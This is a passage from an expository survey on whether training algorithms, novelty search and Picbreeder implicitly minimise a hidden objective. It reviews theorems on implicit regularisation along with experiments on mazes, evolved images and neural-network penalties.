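They also studied a ReLU neuron whose output is multiplied by a second trainable weight, *v*. Gradient flow keeps ‖*w*‖² − *v*² constant, so training that starts near zero ends with the two layers almost equal in size. A hidden function can favour this balance, but they argue that it must give all balanced settings other than zero the same value. Part of that argument rests on simulations rather than proof. With γ = 5 and starting values of *v* as small as 0.00001, the third component of the solution was still negative, and they assume that it would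 remain so as the starting value approaches zero.

### Two datasets with the same solutions

In *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of counterexample into a general method. Their candidate functions may depend on the final parameters and the starting point, but not on the data. In their terms, a function fully characterises training if the endpoint is always its only minimiser among the parameters that fit the data perfectly, and weakly characterises it if the endpoint is always one of its minimisers among those parameters. Any constant function satisfies the weak definition, so a weak characterisation is informative only when the function isn't constant.

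One of their examples is a neuron that outputs *a*/(1 + e^(−*wx*)) for input *x*. Each training run starts at *w* = 0.922 and *a* = 2.868 and uses a single example. If the input is 1 and the target is 1, training ends near *w* = 0.08, *a* = 1.92. If the input is 12.307 and the target is 1.4, it ends near *w* = 0.92, *a* = 1.40. Both settings fit both examples, since each outputs about 1 for the first input and about 1.4 for the second. A fixed function that fully characterised training would therefore have to rank the first setting above the second to account for the first run, and below it to account for the second run. This is the same sort of contradiction as in the three-outcome loop, but it comes from comparing two datasets.

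Vardi and Shamir's positive result doesn't apply here, even though the neuron's output before multiplication by *a* always rises with *wx*. Because *a* is trainable too, a target of 1 no longer fixes the value of *wx*, and the perfect fits form a curve.

Zhang and colleagues' other method uses several datasets that lead to one endpoint. They replace the sigmoid with softplus, ln(1 + e^(*wx*)), and start training at *w* = 0.3, *a* = 1. For each of four inputs between 0.6 and 1.8, they choose the target so that training ends at *w* = 0.3, *a* = −1. The perfect fits for each example form a curve through this endpoint, where the four curves cross at different angles. If a smooth function has its lowest value on every curve at the endpoint, its slope along each curve must be zero there, so it must be level in all directions. Squared distance from the start, which works for linear regression, fails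 because it slopes at the endpoint.

Zhang and colleagues use this method to rule out all smooth, strongly convex functions for networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of activation functions. A strongly convex function curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, so it has only one lowest point on any line. The proof uses datasets with one example each, and they don't know how to extend it to more examples or more layers. Their general theorem for the other method rules out all data-independent functions, but only for activation functions constructed for the purpose.

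### Norms that grow without limit

Before either of these papers, researchers had hoped to find a norm, a measure of a solution's size, that training minimises. They usually tested this idea on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries. A linear network can do this by representing the matrix as a product, *W* = *W*₂*W*₁, and training both factors to match the known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, when the factors start with small values, this procedure finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

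In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) studied a 2 × 2 matrix whose top-left entry, *x*, is unknown. The top-right and bottom-left entries should be 1, and the bottom-right entry should be 0. The nuclear norm and other common norms are smallest at *x* = 0.

The determinant of this matrix is *x* × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 whatever *x* is. Under gradient flow from a balanced start, the determinant of the product never changes sign, and for many common random initialisations it starts positive half the time. From such a start, training can approach an exact fit to the data but never reach it. If the two 1s are already correct and the bottom-right entry is 0.01, a positive determinant requires 0.01*x* > 1, so *x* must be greater than 100. If that entry shrinks to 0.0001, *x* must be greater than 10,000. So if the loss goes to zero, *x* grows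 without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss does go to zero for a two-layer network whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments, the same happened in deeper networks.

The counterexample doesn't require *x* to go to infinity. If the bottom-right target is 0.01 instead of 0, exact fits with a positive determinant exist, but all of them have *x* above 100.

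Razin and Cohen suggest that training lowers the matrix's rank, the number of nonzero singular values. At *x* = 0 both singular values are 1, while at *x* = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is very close to having rank 1. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops this idea further. Razin and Cohen's result is narrower than Vardi and Shamir's because it excludes norms but does not rule out an objective based on approximate rank. The evidence for that objective is incomplete because the theorem covers only training that starts from a matrix with a positive determinant.

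Li and colleagues proved that, in general, no function *R* makes gradient flow on *U* equivalent to mirror descent on the matrix *UU*ᵀ, at least if the loss may change during training. This rules out the standard explanation for a hidden function, but such a function can sometimes exist without the equivalence, as it does for the two-layer fully connected linear network. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports that some deep diagonal networks have no such equivalence even when *R* may change over time.

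### Functions that depend on the data

Vardi and Shamir's theorem doesn't apply if the function may also depend on the training data. They point out in a footnote that such a function always exists, because it can assign 0 to the solution that training reaches and 1 to every other. Training then minimises this function on every dataset, and the same construction works for any other algorithm, which is the redescription claim in mathematical form. But nobody can write the function down for a new dataset without first running the training, so it can't be used to predict what training will do.

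Making the function smoother doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention the squared distance from the solution that training reaches. This function is smooth and strongly convex, but defining it still requires knowing that solution in advance.

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, use a continuity condition to exclude another trivial case. Stochastic gradient descent can never land on certain numbers, and these can be so dense that some lie arbitrarily close to every point. A function that scores these numbers 1 and all others 0 would count as a hidden objective on a literal definition. Dauber and colleagues therefore require that if a function penalises a point, it must penalise all sufficiently close points almost as much. This function fails the condition. Vardi and Shamir's trivial function passes it, though, because every point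 other than the endpoint has a neighbourhood in which all scores are 1. Excluding their function requires limiting how it can depend on the data.

Dauber and colleagues prove this in two stages, for problems in which each example defines a convex loss. Stochastic gradient descent takes one small step per example and outputs the average of the positions it visited. Theorists had already proved that this output does well on new data. They also knew that on some of these problems, a learner that only minimises the training loss can do badly, while one with a suitable regulariser succeeds. A hidden regulariser would therefore be a natural explanation for the success of stochastic gradient descent.

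In the first stage, the regulariser must be the same for every problem. The basic construction has two parameters and a loss whose lowest points form a ray running right from (0, 1). The loss is (*d*₁² + *d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₂²)/2, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the horizontal and vertical displacements from the point on the ray that minimises this expression. Gradient flow from (0, 0) first moves up and to the right, then straight up, and ends at about (0.19, 1). On a second loss, (*w*₂ − 1)²/2, it goes straight up to (0, 1). Both final points minimise both losses, so a fixed regulariser must have the same value at each. A strongly convex regulariser would then have a lower value halfway between them, and that halfway point also minimises both losses, so the regulariser can't explain the outcomes. Dauber and colleagues change the length of the ray and rotate the problem to extend the argument to every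 regulariser that satisfies their continuity condition and isn't constant away from zero.

In the second stage, the regulariser may depend on the distribution that produces the examples, but not on the particular sample. The new construction uses many separate planes. Each example involves one plane and takes one of two forms at random, which send the first step in that plane in different directions. Each form has the same loss at both landing points, so the training loss is the same whichever step was taken. The final position therefore depends on which forms happened to come up, but a regulariser chosen before the sample cannot. A shift of 0.0025 in each of 10,000 planes moves the endpoint by 0.25 overall. Dauber and colleagues prove that every strongly convex regulariser fails on such a distribution with probability at least 0.1, meaning that some other solution has a lower penalty and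 no higher training loss.

Other regularisers are harder to exclude because they may score many solutions equally. For these, Dauber and colleagues ask whether the regulariser narrows the candidates enough to explain good performance on new data. They collect every solution that does at least as well as the algorithm's output on both the training loss and the regulariser. If the regulariser explains the performance, any solution in this set should also do well on new data. The set fails this test if, for some distribution of convex losses, it has a probability of at least 0.1 of containing a solution with no training loss but a substantial expected loss on new data. Dauber and colleagues construct a distribution on which, for every regulariser, the set fails with probability at least 0.1.

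This is a demanding test, because the distribution on which the set fails need not be the one the algorithm was trained on. Dauber and colleagues acknowledge that all the solutions in the set might do well on the actual problem, and they accept that "some form of an implicit bias always exists". But they show that a regulariser cannot guarantee good performance without further facts about the problem. Their result also requires the number of parameters to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples. With far more examples than parameters, keeping the solution inside a ball of fixed size is enough to guarantee similar performance on training data and new data, and that restriction is itself a bias.

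### Approximate objectives and later results

The ReLU neuron does have an approximate objective. Vardi and Shamir prove that if training from zero reaches a perfect fit, the L2 norm of that fit is at most twice the smallest possible. This holds because gradient flow never gets further from the perfect fit with the smallest norm. When the neuron's output for an example is higher than that fit's output, its weighted sum is higher too, and correcting the error brings the two sums closer. Training therefore ends no further from that fit than it started, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of two.

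In their example the approximation is much better than that. At γ = 5, where training ends furthest from (5, −1, 0), the norm of the weights is only 0.08% above the minimum. The minimum-norm solution differs from the trained one by 0.21 in *w*₃ and matches it in the other two weights. The theorem allows a much larger error, since any *s* from −8.8 to 1 would keep the norm within a factor of two of the minimum. Such a bound is still useful for guaranteeing performance on new data, which often requires only that the weights be small. But it doesn't identify the solution training will reach, so it supports only a loose version of the stable-objective claim.

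The negative theorems also concern particular models, and most are proved by constructing datasets on which a proposed function fails. Vardi and Shamir argue that the difficulty extends to larger ReLU networks, because a function that worked for all of them would have to work for the smallest. That argument does not rule out a function that works only for large networks, or only for the kinds of data people normally use.

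Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study a more typical case, replacing the three hand-picked examples with random inputs that have many more dimensions than there are examples. A single ReLU neuron can't output negative numbers, so the best it can do is match the positive targets and output zero for the negative ones. They prove that, with high probability, the examples with positive targets stay active throughout training, while those with negative targets soon become permanently inactive. Training therefore ends at the solution that fits the positive examples and lies nearest to the weights after the first step. This rule depends on the data, but it isn't trivial, because one can apply it after a single training step. They prove a similar result for a pair of neurons, one with positive and one with negative output.

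The endpoint is close to the minimum-norm solution but generally different from it. For *n* examples in *d* dimensions, with independent inputs of equal variance, the distance between the two is proportional to √(*n*/*d*) if a fixed share of the targets are negative, and zero if none are. Adding dimensions shrinks this distance, but it shrinks the length of the minimum-norm solution at the same rate, because more inputs contribute to the same outputs. The distance therefore does not shrink relative to that length.

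The theorem also requires a small initialisation at which every example is active. With random initialisation, an example with a positive target can start inactive and stay inactive, and training then stops without reaching the best possible fit. The minimum-norm solution fits every positive target, so in that case it doesn't even approximately predict where training ends.

*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) identifies another function that depends on the data without being trivial. It studies linear classification when the optimiser Adam uses one example per step. Earlier analyses, in which each step used the whole dataset, found that Adam maximises a margin based on the largest absolute weight. With one example per step, it can instead approach the ordinary L2 maximum margin on some datasets. In general, a simplified version of the algorithm maximises a margin based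 on a norm that the data determine through a system of equations. One could in principle solve these equations for a new dataset without training the classifier, which is not possible with the trivial function. A simpler optimiser, Signum, maximises the margin based on the largest absolute weight at every batch size, so one fixed function predicts its outcome on this class of problems.

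## Experiments with novelty search and other open-ended search

Novelty search, with its archive, growing networks and walled maze, is too complex to analyse with theorems like these. But it is a computer program, so an experimenter can change its score without changing its biases, or the reverse, and see where the search ends up. Lehman and Stanley made both kinds of change in their hard maze.

### Different scores, same biases

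Three versions of the search used the same maze, sensors and mutation settings, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots. One version scored robots by novelty, one by how close they finished to the exit, and one at random. The novelty version solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, the distance version in 3, and the random version in 4.

When scores were random, the walls, the compass and starting with small networks were enough to bring a robot to the exit in about one run in ten. These biases alone therefore can't explain novelty search's success, and the novelty score must account for much of it. The distance score did no better than random scores in this maze, but in an easier one it succeeded in all 40 runs, while random scores succeeded in only 21. Novelty search also succeeded in all 40, and needed about 18,000 robots on average, compared with 56,000 for the distance score.

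Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to mislead a distance score, so results on it might overstate novelty search's advantage. In a later test, they generated 360 mazes at random and evolved small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes than the other two methods. But all three did worse as the route to the exit got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route was over 80 squares.

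### Different walls, same score

Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could leave. They did not change the novelty formula, the behaviour description or the position of the exit. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for search guided by the distance score.

| Score | Outer walls | What the program recorded about each robot | Runs solved |
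|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Closed | Final position | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to exit | Closed | Distance from exit | 3 of 40 |
| Random | Closed | Nothing used for selection | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | Closed | Distance from exit | 11 of 40 |
| Novelty | Two removed | Final position | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to exit | Two removed | Distance from exit | 2 of 100 |

The fall from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100 shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. They kept every robot inside the maze, where the exit also was, so a search for new stopping places was likely to come across it. Removing them added a large area of new places that did not include the exit, and nothing in the search made up for the loss. The walls were a bias that happened to suit the goal rather than a hidden objective, because they did not favour the exit over other places inside the maze.

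The low success rate alone doesn't prove that novelty search isn't pursuing the exit, because the search that scores robots on distance certainly has the exit as its objective and failed almost as often. The robots each search breeds from are better evidence. Robots far outside the maze score badly on distance but can score highly on novelty, so the claim that novelty search pursues the exit fails. The claim that it pursues its stated aim of finding new behaviours is better supported, because a search that spreads over whatever space it can reach should find the exit less often when that space grows, and novelty search did.

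### Different descriptions, same score

The fourth row of the table comes from the variant that described each robot only by its distance from the exit. Rewarding unusual distances rather than short ones raised successes from 3 to 11. (Lehman and Stanley give the lower figure as 4 in this comparison, which makes little difference.) Ordinary novelty search, which used the same formula but a description that distinguished between robots on opposite sides of the exit, succeeded 39 times. If reaching the exit had been novelty search's hidden objective, describing robots by their distance from it should have helped.

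The amount of detail mattered much less. Describing each robot's path by 200 positions, or 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Lehman and Stanley also laid grids over the maze and treated robots in the same square as identical. Of 24 grid sizes, only the two coarsest, two by two and four by four, made much difference. With the four-by-four grid, which distinguishes 16 places, the search needed about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times the usual number. Across all the grids, only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 robots.

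All of these descriptions except the one based on distance from the exit kept distant places distinct. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) examined the effect of merging them. In one experiment, each candidate was a point on a 100 by 100 grid, and the search had to get from one corner to the opposite one, which took about 63,000 candidates on average. They then "folded" the grid along a diagonal, so that each square counted as the same place as its mirror image.

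Folding along the diagonal from start to goal pairs squares that are equally far from the goal. This cut the average to about 27,000 candidates. Folding along the other diagonal leaves exactly as many distinct places, but only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million candidates, because this fold pairs the goal with the starting corner and so makes a candidate that reaches the goal look the same as one that stayed at the start.

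Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that novelty search relies on prior knowledge "inherently connected" to fitness. This supports the critics' charge that designers put their knowledge of the task into the description. But as with the robots' final positions, the score doesn't rank the goal above other places.

They also repeated part of Lehman and Stanley's work on mazes. In the hard maze, recording eight positions instead of one again made no significant difference. They suggest this is because a robot's earlier positions there largely predict its last one, so the extra numbers add little. One position worked better than eight in the easier maze, and much worse in a star-shaped maze, which they had not expected. The 400-number description may therefore be harmless only in the hard maze. Lehman and Stanley cite one other replication, in which Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze results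 in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm that started from random network layouts. The result is therefore less likely to depend on NEAT starting with small networks.

### Traits that no score rewarded

A search can also produce a consistent trait that its score does not measure. In the easier maze, the successful networks averaged about 25 connections under novelty search and 67 under the distance score, although neither score depended on the number of connections. Part of this gap may be due to running time, because NEAT adds connections as it runs and the search took three times as long under the distance score. Running time is a less obvious explanation in the walking task, which has no finish line. In that task, the best networks averaged 88 connections under novelty search and 273 when the score was distance walked. The novelty-search robots also walked further, averaging 4.0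 metres against 2.9.

Another such trait is *evolvability*, the wide scatter of mutated offspring that Doncieux and colleagues found under novelty search. They measured it in a maze and in a task where a robotic arm pushes a ball. Solely for this measurement, they made 5,000 mutated copies of each network. They divided the space of final positions into 2,500 squares and recorded how many squares the copies reached and how evenly the copies were spread. Networks from novelty search did better on both measures than networks from random selection or from a search for a fixed goal.

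To find the cause, Doncieux and colleagues tried another score that favours new places, rewarding candidates for finishing far outside the region already explored. But once candidates had reached the borders of the space, evolvability fell, because networks whose offspring stayed at the border now scored best. In a second test, they ran novelty search normally for a while, replaced the population with random networks, and froze the set of earlier behaviours against which the program measures novelty. Evolvability stayed low, but it soon recovered when they instead let the set keep changing after the restart.

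Evolvability therefore depends on a novelty score that keeps changing. Selection favours evolvable networks only while moving around raises that score. Freezing the comparison set removes this link, and the search then does nothing to restore evolvability. By the pursuit test, evolvability is a side effect rather than a hidden objective.

Novelty search does not always make networks more evolvable as a side effect. Doncieux and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which it produced less evolvable networks than fitness-based search, in a walking task and in mazes with narrow corridors. They suggest that solutions in those tasks are fragile, so few offspring get from one novel area to another.

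*Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) argues from a series of simulated models that evolvability can increase even without any pressure to adapt. If evolvability is heritable, lineages that change more with each mutation will spread faster through the space of possible forms. Suppose half of a population moves one step left or right at random in each generation, and the other half moves three steps. After 100 generations, about 27% of the fast movers will be more than 30 steps from where they started, compared with 0.2% of the slow movers. Almost every organism that far out will be a fast mover, even though the two groups are still the same size.

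In this example, only the distribution of forms has changed, but Lehman and Stanley's second mechanism also changes their numbers. If the first organisms to reach an empty niche can multiply there, and fast movers tend to arrive first, fast movers become more common. An observer who saw evolvability rise in such a population might easily conclude that something was selecting for it. However, the effect seems to need room to spread, since random selection did not produce high evolvability in the enclosed tasks that Doncieux and colleagues studied.

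### Picbreeder's images as targets

On Picbreeder, people choose which candidates reproduce, whereas the maze experiments used a formula. A user sees 15 images, picks one or more as parents, and gets a new set of mutated offspring. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these images again. They used Picbreeder's software, but replaced the users with a score for resemblance to the target image. They also increased the population from 15 to 150 and did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

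| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded | Connections in original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | none succeeded |

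The skull originally took 74 generations of 15 images each, about 1,100 in all. Each attempt to evolve it again evaluated about 4.5 million images and failed. Woolley and Stanley blame the objective. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a score for resemblance to a skull doesn't measure whether an image is a useful ancestor of one.

That may well be part of the explanation, but the comparison is uneven. Nobody on Picbreeder set out to make that skull, and if other mutations had come up, the users would have published something else. The 74 generations measure how long it took to find *an* interesting image, which is a much larger target than one specified image. The clearest example is the image called Simple, which came from a randomly generated network in the first generation. Finding it took no search, just as any hand of cards is easy to deal once.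 Woolley and Stanley remark that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch.

One search method can reach a target that another cannot. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) notes that evolving towards a single Picbreeder target fails, that adding a search for diversity helps, and that gradient descent works well if the network's layout is fixed in advance. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues tried three times to reproduce the skull using gradient descent on the sparse layout that Picbreeder had evolved, and it got stuck each time. When they converted that layout into a standard one with dense layers, gradient descent reproduced the image. The target was the skull in every case, so success depended on the biases of the method as well as on having an objective.

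### Whether Picbreeder's encoding favours some images

Picbreeder's encoding appears to favour some kinds of images. Its networks receive each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre of the image. Woolley and Stanley say that this extra distance input "provides a bias towards appealing images", because it makes circular patterns easy to produce. Lehman and Stanley's claim in their chapter that Picbreeder has "no bias in the encoding towards particular classes of images" is therefore hard to accept as it stands. If it were true, the faces, cars and butterflies would all be due to the users.

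The functions inside the networks add a bias towards symmetry. One of them is a bell curve, which in Picbreeder's version is 2e^(−*x*²) − 1. It gives the same value, 0.56, at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives *x* only through this function, the left half of the image must mirror the right. A single neuron is enough for this, whereas a network without symmetric functions would have to match the two halves less directly. Sine functions similarly make repeated stripes easy to produce. As in the maze, starting with small networks also favours simple results.

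A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Many of the things users recognised, such as faces and butterflies, are symmetrical, and the encoding made them easier to find than equally detailed images without symmetry. But nothing in the encoding is specific to butterflies or skulls. Kumar and colleagues say the vast majority of images it can produce are uninterpretable blobs, so users had to pick out the few that looked like something.

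This does not make symmetry an objective of the software, because the users rank the images, not the program. Kumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find symmetry beautiful, so Picbreeder's results combine a bias in what the program proposes with a preference in the users who choose. One could separate the two by replacing the users while keeping the encoding, or by removing the bell curve and the distance input while keeping the users. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* partly does the first by replacing the users with AI models that can interpret images. The models set their own objectives, so the system still has no explicit overall objective, but they may have learned a preference for symmetry from people.

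### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder to study how a search's history affects the resulting network when the output is fixed. They took the networks that users had evolved to draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. For each, they trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same image, using the dense version of the evolved layout and random starting weights. The trained copies of the skull and butterfly look identical to the originals.

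Drawing each neuron's output as an image shows how a network builds up the picture. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, whereas the trained network assembles the two halves from unrelated patterns and has no such symmetry until its final layer. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing single weights in the evolved skull network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, most such changes broke the symmetry or distorted several parts at once. The difference remained when the researchers changed many weights together in random directions. Networks built only from ReLU units were similarly disorganised inside.

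Both networks draw the same picture, so a score based only on the picture cannot explain why their internal structures differ. The difference must come from how each search reached its network. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between generations 20 and 36, long before anything resembled a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished image, and nothing in that process favoured establishing symmetry first.

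But the two methods also differ in other ways. One grows networks through mutation and human selection, while the other adjusts the weights of a full-sized network. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution of NEAT's gradual growth is not well understood. They suspect that it matters less than the absence of a fixed target, because Woolley and Stanley also used NEAT and got bloated networks when they set images as targets.

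The sizes of those networks are weak evidence for this. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the final networks have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target. The original crescent network has only 7 connections, while the original skull network has 57. The final size may therefore depend more on the experiment's settings than on having an objective.

The evidence is also narrow. It covers three pictures, each drawn by a small network that does nothing else, and two of the paper's four authors are Lehman and Stanley. Kumar and colleagues did publish the effects of varying every weight, so others can check whether the paper's illustrations are typical. Kumar and colleagues also hypothesise that large language models may be disorganised in a similar way. A more direct test of their explanation would be to train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in order,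 from the first symmetrical shape to the finished image. If the result were as well organised as the evolved network, the order of the images would matter more than the mutations or the network's growth. The test would still not show how much of that order came from the users' taste and how much from an encoding that makes symmetry easy.

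## Experiments on the biases of neural network training

Picbreeder and gradient descent differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference shaped the skull networks. Studies of training alone can be more precise, because a researcher can replace one suspected source of bias, such as the noise of small batches, with an explicit penalty. If the results stay the same, the bias acts like an objective, at least on the data used.

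Geiping and colleagues tested whether an explicit penalty could replace the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). They trained image classifiers on the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise, and added a penalty on the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained with SGD. They also trained for longer and clipped large gradients, so the penalty alone did not produce this result. The form of the penalty came from theory rather than from a fit to trained networks, which counts in favour of the stable-objective claim. But equal accuracy is a loose standard, because two networks can each misclassify 5% of the images without misclassifying the same ones.

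### Guessing without an optimiser

Chiang and colleagues went further in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) by removing the optimiser. Their program draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training data. This procedure doesn't rank one perfect fit above another, so any bias must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, much like the rule that proposed A 90% of the time. The method is practical only for tiny problems. If a random network labels each image correctly half the time, fitting ten images takes about 1,000 guesses on average, and fitting thirty takes about a billion.

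According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Chiang and colleagues found that guessing did about as well as gradient descent on new data, and improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein then pointed to confounding factors in those experiments. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

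Alexander and colleagues avoided such confounding by proving theorems about a simpler task, reconstructing a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Their model is a product of weight matrices, as in the matrix completion problem that Razin and Cohen studied. For example, suppose the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix is 0.2 and 0.4, and the bottom row is 0.4 and an unknown entry. If the matrix has rank 1, its determinant is zero, so the unknown entry must be 0.8.

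In a very wide network, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become almost independent, so matching three of them gives almost no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved, for linear networks and some nonlinear ones, that as width grows, guessing becomes no better on new measurements than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank 1, so a guess that matches the three known entries will usually have about 0.8 in the fourth place. They also proved that guessing becomes perfect as depth grows in linear networks with suitably scaled random weights. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

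Good performance on new data is therefore weak evidence of a hidden objective. The architecture alone can produce such performance in the deep networks, without any ranking of solutions. The wide networks need a bias from gradient descent, but the theorem doesn't show that this bias minimises any function.

### Estimating a hidden penalty

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to infer the hidden penalty from a trained network. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the gradients of the two cancel. So if training ends where the loss still has a slope, a hidden penalty would need the opposite gradient at that point. They choose a family of candidate penalties and find the one whose gradient fits best.

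Early stopping is the simplest case. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and a loss of (*w* − 4)²/2, and training takes two gradient descent steps from zero with a learning rate of 0.5. The weight moves to 2 and then to 3, where the loss still has a slope of −1. A penalty of λ*w*²/2 has a slope of 3λ there, so the two slopes cancel if λ = 1/3, and training to convergence with this penalty also ends at 3.

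The fitted penalty also works if the target changes from 4 to 8, since both procedures then end at 6. But if the inputs shrink so that the loss becomes (*w* − 4)²/4, two steps end at 1.75, while minimizing the loss with the fitted penalty gives 2.4. The penalty that describes early stopping depends on the inputs and the number of steps, and an earlier theorem by Ali and colleagues gives the exact formula. With that formula, a researcher can recalculate the penalty for new inputs instead of relying on the fitted number, which would give wrong predictions.

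Rudoler and colleagues tested their method against that formula on linear regression with ten weights and 1,000 examples. The predicted penalty is a matrix with 55 free numbers, but one trained model gives only ten equations. They recovered the whole matrix by combining ten models trained on the same inputs with different targets. They also fitted a simpler penalty with ten numbers to a single model. This penalty did not match the theory, yet training with it gave exactly the same weights as early stopping.

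That second result is a practical example of the redescription problem. Two different penalties can have the same gradient at the point where training ends, and no measurement at that point can distinguish them. As Rudoler and colleagues say, an estimated penalty may reproduce the trained weights without being the true one.

The method did less well on dropout, a technique that switches off random hidden units during training. For linear models, theorists have shown that dropout resembles a penalty on squared weights, with a strength that depends on the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and fitted a plain penalty on squared weights to each. The fit explained only a small part of the gradient. The team then retrained ten of these networks from their original starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted penalty.

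| Training method | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, fitted penalty | 97.85% |

The penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit. All ten retrained networks did worse than the dropout networks they were meant to match, although every network classified every training image correctly. The fitted coefficients were around one billionth, too small to have much effect. This may be partly because the method examines the final weights. A network that already fits its training data has almost no slope left in its loss, so these weights contain little information about what guided training earlier.

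The failure rules out only one penalty, and a more complex, data-dependent one might still work. It is also unknown whether a penalty fitted on one dataset or architecture would work on another. In the dropout experiment, the penalty failed on the same data it was fitted to.

### Designing a bias in advance

A stronger test is to choose the function first and then build a training process that favours its minima. Li and colleagues proved that this is possible in principle for many convex penalties. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues tried it with a non-convex preference for weights of exactly −1 or 1 in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (2026).

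Their program stores each weight as two numbers, *u* and *v*, and calculates

*w* = *v*(3*u*² − *v*² + 3)/2

Training noise multiplies *u* by a factor that varies around 1. This tends to shrink *u*, since a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original. Once *u* is near zero, *w* is about *v*(3 − *v*²)/2, which is flat at *v* = 1 and *v* = −1. Moving *v* from 1 to 0.9 or 1.1, for instance, only lowers *w* from about 1 to about 0.985. The gradient vanishes at the flat points, so training can settle there even if the noise continues.

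Aladrah and colleagues tested this on an Ising model from physics, which consists of spins that each point up or down. Its energy depends on a coupling between every pair of spins. They used 60 spins and set each of the 1,770 couplings to −1 or 1 at random. The task was to recover the couplings from 1,062 energy measurements, too few for ordinary regression. One model used the new parametrisation with no penalty. Another trained the couplings directly with an explicit penalty, (*w*² − 1)², and a third used neither the parametrisation nor the penalty.

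Over ten runs, ordinary regression had a total error of 893, or about 0.5 per coupling. The explicit penalty and the new parametrisation both recovered the couplings almost perfectly, with total errors of 2.4 × 10⁻¹² and 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ respectively.

This does not show that the two methods minimise the same function. With so many measurements, almost certainly only one set of binary couplings fits them all, and any method with a strong enough bias towards −1 and 1 would find it. A harder test would use few enough measurements that several binary solutions fit, and check whether both methods find the same one.

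The evidence about new data is also limited. The ten runs used the same couplings, measurements and starting point, and differed only in the randomness in training. Aladrah and colleagues also chose the step size and noise level by comparing the results with the true couplings, which a real user would not know. They had to add noise to the new model's training targets to keep *u* shrinking, so the preference comes from the parametrisation and the noise together.

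### Which copy of the identity SGD selects

The entropic loss adds a penalty on the expected squared minibatch gradient. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the existing theory of this loss in detail in *Learning the identity*. They trained networks with two linear layers to output their own input, using training targets that contained random noise. The layers are residual, meaning that each adds its result to its input, so a network with all its weights at zero already copies the input perfectly.

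Many other settings copy the input equally well, as long as the second layer undoes what the first does. With one number per layer, this is the same two-parameter model as before, for which the entropic loss predicts that the two numbers will drift towards equal size. SGD quickly reached the curve of perfect solutions and then, as predicted, drifted along it until both layers multiplied by 1 or both by −1.

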